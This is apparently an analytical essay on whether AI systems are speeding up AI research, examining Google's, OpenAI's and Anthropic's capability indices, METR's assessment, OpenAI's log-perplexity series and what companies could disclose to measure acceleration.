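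The two statements also had different audiences. A safety report that found substantial acceleration would bring Google closer to one of its warning levels, whereas a chief executive who credits self-improvement gives investors a reason to accept high spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and Faisal reports that it lost about half a trillion dollars in market value in one day because of worries about this spending.

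The safety report is much better evidence than the interview about the pace of research up to Argon, because it addresses a defined question and includes measurements. The interview is a reason to expect more AI involvement in later models, but it can't be used to quantify gains. As Radar Digital points out, Google disclosed neither the share of computing that agents control nor how much of the recent improvement came from automated research. The only concrete gain Faisal mentions is the 1% cut in Gemini's training time from 2025. If AI was a major factor, nearly all of its contribution must have come from something other than that cut.

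### OpenAI's index

OpenAI also has an internal capability index, the "OpenAI ECI". The company's November report on research acceleration lists it as an output, along with lines of code changed and research experiments. The report also covers inputs, such as agent use and its cost relative to human labor, and measures of the research process.

Only the last of these three outputs measures the quality of the resulting models. Lines of code and experiments measure researchers' activity, and both can grow quickly while models improve at their usual rate. OpenAI made a similar distinction in September. It expected overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of activity, although its staff sensed a meaningful acceleration.

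The name suggests that the index follows Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. If so, it can't separate better methods from larger training runs either. A company's own version can include unreleased models, run every test under the same conditions, and add private benchmarks that have not leaked into training data. But the company's researchers may work toward the same private benchmarks it uses to judge their progress.

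A capability index such as the ECI can't yet show whether the latest increase in agent use has helped. The median OpenAI researcher's daily use roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October. The public ECI frontier advances by about 2.3 points in two months, and the measurement error for a single model is about 2 points. Even if the pace doubled, the extra gain would be little more than the error on one score. Research findings also take months to reach a finished model, so any effect may not have appeared yet.

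For the same reason, a straight index would be compatible with OpenAI's expectation in September. If a fourfold increase in agent use eventually sped up progress by 10%, researchers would rightly feel that their work had changed and the activity charts would rise steeply, but the capability line would look almost the same for years.

### How a straight line can hide AI's help

A straight trend doesn't prove that AI has contributed nothing new. Researchers use up the easy improvements first, and each later one tends to take more work, so progress might have slowed without AI. The trend would stay straight if AI made up the shortfall.

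The next table shows a simple case. Progress that people make without AI starts at 1.10 log-units a year, a threefold gain, and shrinks by 10% every year. AI adds exactly enough to keep the total constant.

| Year | People's progress (log-units) | AI's addition (log-units) | Total (log-units) | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.10 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 1.10 | 19% |
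| 4 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 1.10 | 34% |

After five years, AI has made the technology 2.7 times as efficient as it would otherwise be, but the line on the chart is still straight. An analyst would find no trend break, and better data wouldn't help, because the overall rate of improvement didn't change.

Someone who believes in a large AI contribution could use this argument to explain away any flat result, by saying that progress would otherwise have slowed by just that amount. But the two would cancel out only if AI's contribution grew about as fast as people's progress shrank, which would be a coincidence. An AI contribution that keeps growing rapidly will eventually exceed the shortfall and bend the trend line upward. A hidden contribution is therefore plausible while it is modest, but much less plausible if it is supposed to have doubled every few months for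 years.

Data on research inputs would make the argument testable. Suppose that, before coding agents, a laboratory had to increase its combined staff and experiment compute by 50% a year to keep its index rising at a constant rate. If those inputs then grew by only 30% in a year and the index kept rising at the same rate, something supplied the equivalent of 15% more inputs (1.50/1.30 = 1.15). AI would be the obvious candidate. If the inputs grew by 50% as before, there would be no shortfall for AI to explain. Google's steady slope is consistent with either case, and telling them apart would require a history of its research inputs.

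A capability index can hide a change in how fast efficiency improves, even if research never gets harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* attributes 0.297 units of capability growth a year to better methods and nearly as much to growing compute. If compute growth slowed from fivefold to threefold a year, its contribution would fall by 0.086 units. For the index to keep rising at the same rate, better methods would have to add 0.383 units a year, 29% more than before. Efficiency would then be improving almost tenfold a year instead of sixfold, with no change in the index's trend.

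Readers can just as easily make the opposite error, because the index could stay on its trend line if compute grew faster than usual while progress in methods slowed. Outsiders therefore can't infer much about efficiency from a straight capability trend unless the company also reports its compute.

### What companies could disclose

Training compute would be the most valuable addition, because outsiders could then separate better methods from larger training runs, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does. The paper also proposes looking for an acceleration in the scores as a sign of recursive self-improvement. If companies object that compute figures reveal too much about the size and cost of their models, they could publish ratios instead, such as a model having used 2.5 times the training compute of its predecessor. Ratios are enough because the method depends only on differences in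 the logarithm of compute.

The company should also report an error interval for each score, the date each model finished training, and which models share a pre-training run. Completion dates let an analyst tell faster research from faster releases. The choice of models can matter as much as their scores, as dprkay showed by redrawing METR's chart of Anthropic's models with only the public models and then with only the Opus family.

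Even complete compute data would not show the gains from faster kernels and better schedules. To measure those gains, a company could run an internal version of the nanoGPT speedrun. Every quarter, it would use its best current methods to train a medium-sized model to the same score on the same type of chip. It would then publish the chip-hours used as a percentage of the first result. If the figure fell from 100 to 70 in a year, the gain would be 0.36 log-units. The test would cost little compared with a leading model's training run, and the published percentage would not reveal the company's methods.

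Such a series would show how fast efficiency improves. To attribute the improvements, researchers could also record the measured saving from each change in the quarterly test, who or what proposed it, and how much work people did. If AI systems proposed changes worth 0.09 of the 0.36 log-units, their direct share would be 25%, though people might soon have found some of those changes themselves. A laboratory could estimate the indirect benefit by randomly withholding its newest agents from some projects for a few months. Managers would dislike slowing their own teams, but a small experiment would provide better evidence than surveys.

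Companies could also make their judgments harder to adjust afterwards. Before testing its next model, Google could publish the score its trend predicts and how far above that score a result would have to be for it to regard the difference as acceleration. With a slope of 0.1 points a month, the predicted score for a model six months later is 0.6 points higher. If the company also stated in advance how much of any excess it would attribute to additional compute, the model's score would test an explanation like the one for Argon.

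Outside review can help where confidentiality is unavoidable, but METR's assessment of Anthropic shows its limits. Naam criticizes Anthropic for making METR redact the most compelling evidence while saying that it would soon cross a threshold for doubling the pace of progress. He says OpenAI has set the standard for disclosure and Google has begun to follow, and he wants laboratories to compete over how much they publish. Published compute ratios and a quarterly training test would let other researchers do the calculation themselves, instead of relying on a second opinion from reviewers who can see everything but explain little.

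## When a trend does bend, and what may have caused it

Three trends bent between 2024 and 2026. The best capability scores across the industry began rising almost twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's scores did the same in late 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI's measure of how well its models predict text began improving about seven times as fast. Many people credit AI with the two later bends, but human discoveries and larger training runs can also bend a trend.

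### Questions to ask of a break

1. Was AI already doing much of the research? Findings take months to reach a finished model, so AI can't have caused a break that began before it was doing substantial research, or only a few weeks afterwards.
2. Did the company use more training compute or a larger model? If so, an analyst should first subtract the gain expected from the extra compute. The division is never exact, because some methods help more in larger training runs.
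3. Did other companies see a similar break? The leading companies have coding agents of comparable ability, so agents should speed up all of them at around the same time. A new training method that spreads from one company to the next would instead produce a break at each in turn.
4. Is it a jump or a new slope? A larger class of model can raise scores once, while a lasting increase in research speed makes the line steeper.
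5. Does the measure track efficiency? A capability index also rises with training compute, and a measure of text prediction misses whatever a model learns after pre-training.

The break can also be converted into compute. Based on the figures in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the current pace of 14 ECI points a year corresponds to about 3.38 log-units a year from compute and better methods combined. One point therefore corresponds to 0.24 log-units, or about 24 separate savings of 1%.

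### The 2024 break in capability scores

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon, and two indices, one of mathematics benchmarks and one based on WeirdML. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

Epoch AI compared its eight candidate curves by adding one model at a time to the fit and measuring each curve's errors on later models. It then removed individual data points to see whether a different curve would have performed best. This check matters when a series has only a few dozen models, because a single unusual model can change the result.

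On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

The dates fit this explanation only roughly. Epoch AI puts the ECI's 90% acceleration in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024, while the first reasoning models appeared in September. But if an analyst fits the trend with two connected lines, a sudden jump in scores can make the change in slope look earlier than it was. If scores jumped by 2.8 points in September as the slope rose from about 7 to 14 points a year, the lines would meet five months earlier, in April.

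Within a few months, developers gave models more compute for answering questions, and models began to write out their reasoning. Developers also made heavier use of reinforcement learning (RL) in that period. In RL, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A comparison in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) suggests how much these changes helped. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. If those scores use the ECI's scale, the gap equals about three years of progress at the pace before the break.

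Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning (RL) has not focused on such conditions. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and RL works best. A general rise in research efficiency should have sped up progress on WeirdML too, so the lack of acceleration there is evidence against that explanation, though weak evidence because the benchmark's record is short.

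AI-discovered optimizations can explain almost none of the 2024 break. Coding agents were still poor at research then. A 90% acceleration is about 1.6 extra log-units a year, which would take roughly 160 additional savings of 1% each year. The two gains that Google has measured from that period, in scheduling and in training Gemini, add up to less than 0.02 log-units, even if we treat them as savings on the same resource.

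It is still unclear how much each of the simultaneous changes contributed. A developer could test this by adding RL, longer reasoning and extra compute one at a time to the same pre-trained model. Regardless, people nearly doubled the slope of a major trend without much help from AI, so the size of a later break is poor evidence that AI caused it.

### Anthropic's faster pace since October 2025

According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on interviews with employees and about 11 weeks of access to internal data, from mid-August to late October 2026. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

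METR's overall estimate is less precise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes it as about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which are also the tasks on which RL improves performance most.

METR attributes only part of the break to AI. Cotra says the pace may have first picked up for a mix of reasons, but AI is probably the main reason it is still high. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for this. METR also acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

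The timing is evidence against AI having started the break. Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading less than 1% of its research in February 2026, four months after scores began rising faster. Researchers may already have benefited from AI that wrote code under their direction. But in spring 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to speed up progress much.

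In METR's account, other causes started the acceleration and AI sustained it, which avoids this problem. But if the original causes had continued while AI added to them, the line should have steepened again during 2026. Either the original causes faded as AI's contribution grew, or there was a second bend that the data are too noisy to show. dprkay leans toward a second bend, with progress about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and about twice as fast only recently.

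#### The argument that RL arrived late

The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts that now includes one on METR's report. In this account, the 2024 break was mainly OpenAI's. Its models began improving faster and took over the frontier, so the industry's best scores followed OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025. That break was also roughly twofold and is visible in the public ECI without any internal models.

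Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, and neither is moving at four times its original pace. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup, which came about a year later, should not have the same cause, large-scale RL for reasoning.

The lack of a similar speedup at other companies supports this argument. OpenAI's agents were doing more hours of work than its human staff by the summer of 2026, yet the ECI shows no matching new break, and Google DeepMind's index has kept rising steadily. If agents of similar quality doubled the pace at one company, the others should at least have started to speed up. They may still speed up, since some of the heaviest agent use is too recent to have affected finished models.

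The similar size of the two breaks is less persuasive, because METR's range for Anthropic is wide enough to include many multiples other than two. Anthropic had also released a model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic greatly expanded its RL later that year and not before, and outsiders don't know whether it did.

METR reports that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. RL could still be the cause, because a company can move compute from pre-training to RL without changing the total. That shift has a limit, and dprkay suspects that RL's share is now too high to double again. But OpenAI's faster pace has lasted for two years since its own trend bent, so a sustained faster pace at Anthropic would not rule out RL as the cause.

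#### The argument from a larger model

A larger model can score higher even if research has not sped up. When dprkay allowed for a jump at the arrival of the larger Mythos models, the acceleration shrank by 30%. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use Mythos, raised the change in slope only from 1.63 to 1.69 times.

The rest is hard to attribute to size. Fitted by themselves, the Opus models' scores recently rose by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the line through the Mythos models. A larger class of model can speed up gains in a smaller one only indirectly, through distillation, if Anthropic trains Opus on the outputs of Mythos. But Opus 5.5 already scores close to the Mythos line, so dprkay thinks distillation is only part of the answer.

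Compute figures also suggest that scale was not the main cause. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. The Mythos models could still be exceptions, and METR's statement about compute growth could be true even if one model used an unusually large amount.

More recent scores suggest a lasting change of slope. According to Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, Anthropic has an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, while its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. At 28 points a year, the difference is about three months of progress. A reply in the same thread describes the score as on trend.

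#### How much AI could have contributed

Suppose METR is right that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, so that AI alone makes capabilities improve 1.7 times as fast. Training compute supplies nearly half of the usual growth in capabilities, so if its growth is unchanged, methods would have to improve about 2.34 times as fast to make up the difference. If labor and experiment compute are weighted equally, research labor would have to become 2.34², or about 5.5, times as productive.

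That is nearly twice the 2.9 needed when we count progress in methods alone. Agents would have to do about 91% of all research labor ten times as fast. If they also got 2.3 times as much out of each experiment, as *TasteVal* found for Opus 5.5 on small problems, the share would fall to about 64%. Both shares are far above the 26% of research that Claude led in August.

Cotra starts from a full doubling and estimates that labor had to become 4 to 9 times as productive at first, rising to perhaps 10 times by now because later improvements are harder to find. The current figure is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report. This agreement is limited evidence for either number, because people have misjudged such speedups before and Cotra's estimate assumes that AI caused the doubling.

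Some of the acceleration may not have required more research effort. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says progress can speed up because researchers get more work done or because progress becomes easier, and he gives RL as an example of the latter. The more RL contributed to Anthropic's break, the less extra labor is needed to explain it. Hiring may also have contributed. According to dprkay, 2 of the 11 researchers quoted by METR mentioned it as a major factor, and another preferred a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

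AI-discovered optimizations in the narrow sense probably explain little of this break. If Anthropic's earlier pace was close to the industry's, a 1.9-fold acceleration adds about 3.0 log-units a year. A saving as large as OpenAI's 20% cut in serving costs would supply 7% of that if it applied to all of Anthropic's training. AI assistance more broadly could explain much more, perhaps half or more of the acceleration, but the public evidence is also compatible with a much smaller share.

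It would help most to know how much RL compute went into each Claude model since 2024, even if Anthropic published only ratios. If RL compute surged in late 2025 and then grew slowly while AECI scores kept rising at their new pace, something else must have sustained that pace, and AI would be the most likely cause. If RL compute grew quickly throughout, nostalgebraist's explanation would be sufficient without any contribution from AI.

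### OpenAI's log-perplexity since February 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published internal measurements of how well the company's models predict text after pre-training. He argues that laboratories should use this measure to compare models and to set shared safety standards. The quantity is log-perplexity, which researchers also call pre-training loss:

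$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in a test text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better prediction. A log-perplexity of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 40%, and 0.76 means 47%.

The next table shows the abilities that Pachocki connects with different levels, according to 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews. The probabilities follow from the formula.

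| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | New abilities that nobody yet knows how to test |

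Two days later, METR published an analysis of the series, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. METR fitted two connected lines and left out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR calls the acceleration very striking, and discusses how to interpret it and what further data would help.

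#### A stall followed by a recovery

The factor of seven is large partly because the earlier period includes a long stall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, score almost the same. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Before the stall, log-perplexity fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in at most about a year. The new pace is at most about twice that. Two rounded values can't establish a trend, but they make 2026 look less like a break with all of OpenAI's history.

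During the stall, OpenAI had good reasons to focus on post-training. According to Epoch AI, new post-training techniques could match GPT-4.5's performance with about $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but mostly in ways that log-perplexity doesn't measure.

A forum user proposes a detailed explanation of the recovery in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, while its researchers kept developing better methods. A model code-named Spud then appeared around March 2026, close to the bend. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pre-training problems, applied the accumulated methods and used chips that had become available in the meantime. About five or six months separate Spud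 from the GPT-6.2 Astra generation, enough time for another large training run.

gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, only that other explanations have to beat it. It is the best starting point because it accounts for both the stall and the timing. Methods that work better at larger scale would make the recovery steeper still, since OpenAI would receive their full benefit only when it trained larger models again.

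#### What the measure can distort

The length of tokens affects the score. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the series may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer produces 10% fewer tokens for the same text. Each token then carries more information and is harder to guess, so an equally good model would score 1.01 instead of 0.91. Such a change could have hidden real progress during the stall, but it would not explain a bend in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

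The test text is also small and consists of OpenAI's own code. A model trained on more code, or on code similar to OpenAI's, could improve more on this test than on ordinary text. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

Log-perplexity bent, but two other measures of capability, the ECI and METR's own MCI, show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note in which METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A 2025 model with weaker pre-training could perhaps make up for it by reasoning for longer, so better pre-training in 2026 would have added less to its successors' scores. METR presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed the note less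 thoroughly than its usual reports.

It is also hard to convert log-perplexity into efficiency. Researchers often describe the relationship as

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is log-perplexity and $C$ is effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants, and $E$ is the part of the text that no model could ever predict. Nobody knows $E$ for OpenAI's test text. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, chosen for illustration, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes six times the effective compute when $E$ is zero, but 95 times when $E$ is 0.5. The same curve could therefore represent a modest improvement or an enormous one.

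#### Anthropic's response

On December 4, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he sees drawbacks in using it to limit progress, mainly because it leaves out RL.

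A limit on loss would also change what companies do. According to Lorica, Anthropic is concerned that laboratories would have a reason to get more out of RL, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. These are objections to a limit rather than to the data, but the data's omission of RL still matters for judging AI's contribution. If agents mainly helped a company with RL, its loss curve would stay on trend while its models improved faster.

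Loss curves from two companies can also show whether both bent at the same time. Only changes within each company's curve are comparable, because loss values depend on the test text and on how it is split into tokens, and both differ between companies. A simultaneous bend would be some evidence for a shared cause, such as coding agents. If only OpenAI's curve bent, a backlog of its own research would be a more likely cause.

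#### How much AI could have contributed

AI is very unlikely to have started the break in OpenAI's trend. The models on the new slope began to appear around March 2026 and were developed earlier, but OpenAI's agents did fewer hours of work than its staff until June. AI may have contributed to the later models. OpenAI's staff credit Codex with helping to generate key pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, and according to 杨, Pachocki writes that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pre-training algorithms.

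Savings from faster kernels would affect this series only if OpenAI used the saved time to train for longer. With the illustrative values above, a 1% saving would then lower log-perplexity by 0.0003 to 0.0008, which is half a day to two days of progress at the new pace. AI systems would have to find about 175 to 510 such savings a year to account for the entire break. AI-discovered improvements to the training method could be much larger, but OpenAI has not published a list of them with measured gains.

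OpenAI could make the cause much clearer by publishing the relative training compute of the 13 models. It could also report loss per character instead of per token, and add a second test text that isn't code. The best test would be to train two medium-sized models with the same compute, one using the methods of late 2025 and the other using current methods, and to record whether people or AI proposed each change in method.

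Even without those data, the explanations imply different outcomes for 2027. On gw's account, the decline should slow unless compute keeps growing unusually fast, because OpenAI can use up a backlog of research and spare chips only once. Pachocki expects the opposite. He thinks a burst of breakthroughs in pre-training algorithms, partly due to AI, could come as early as 2027.
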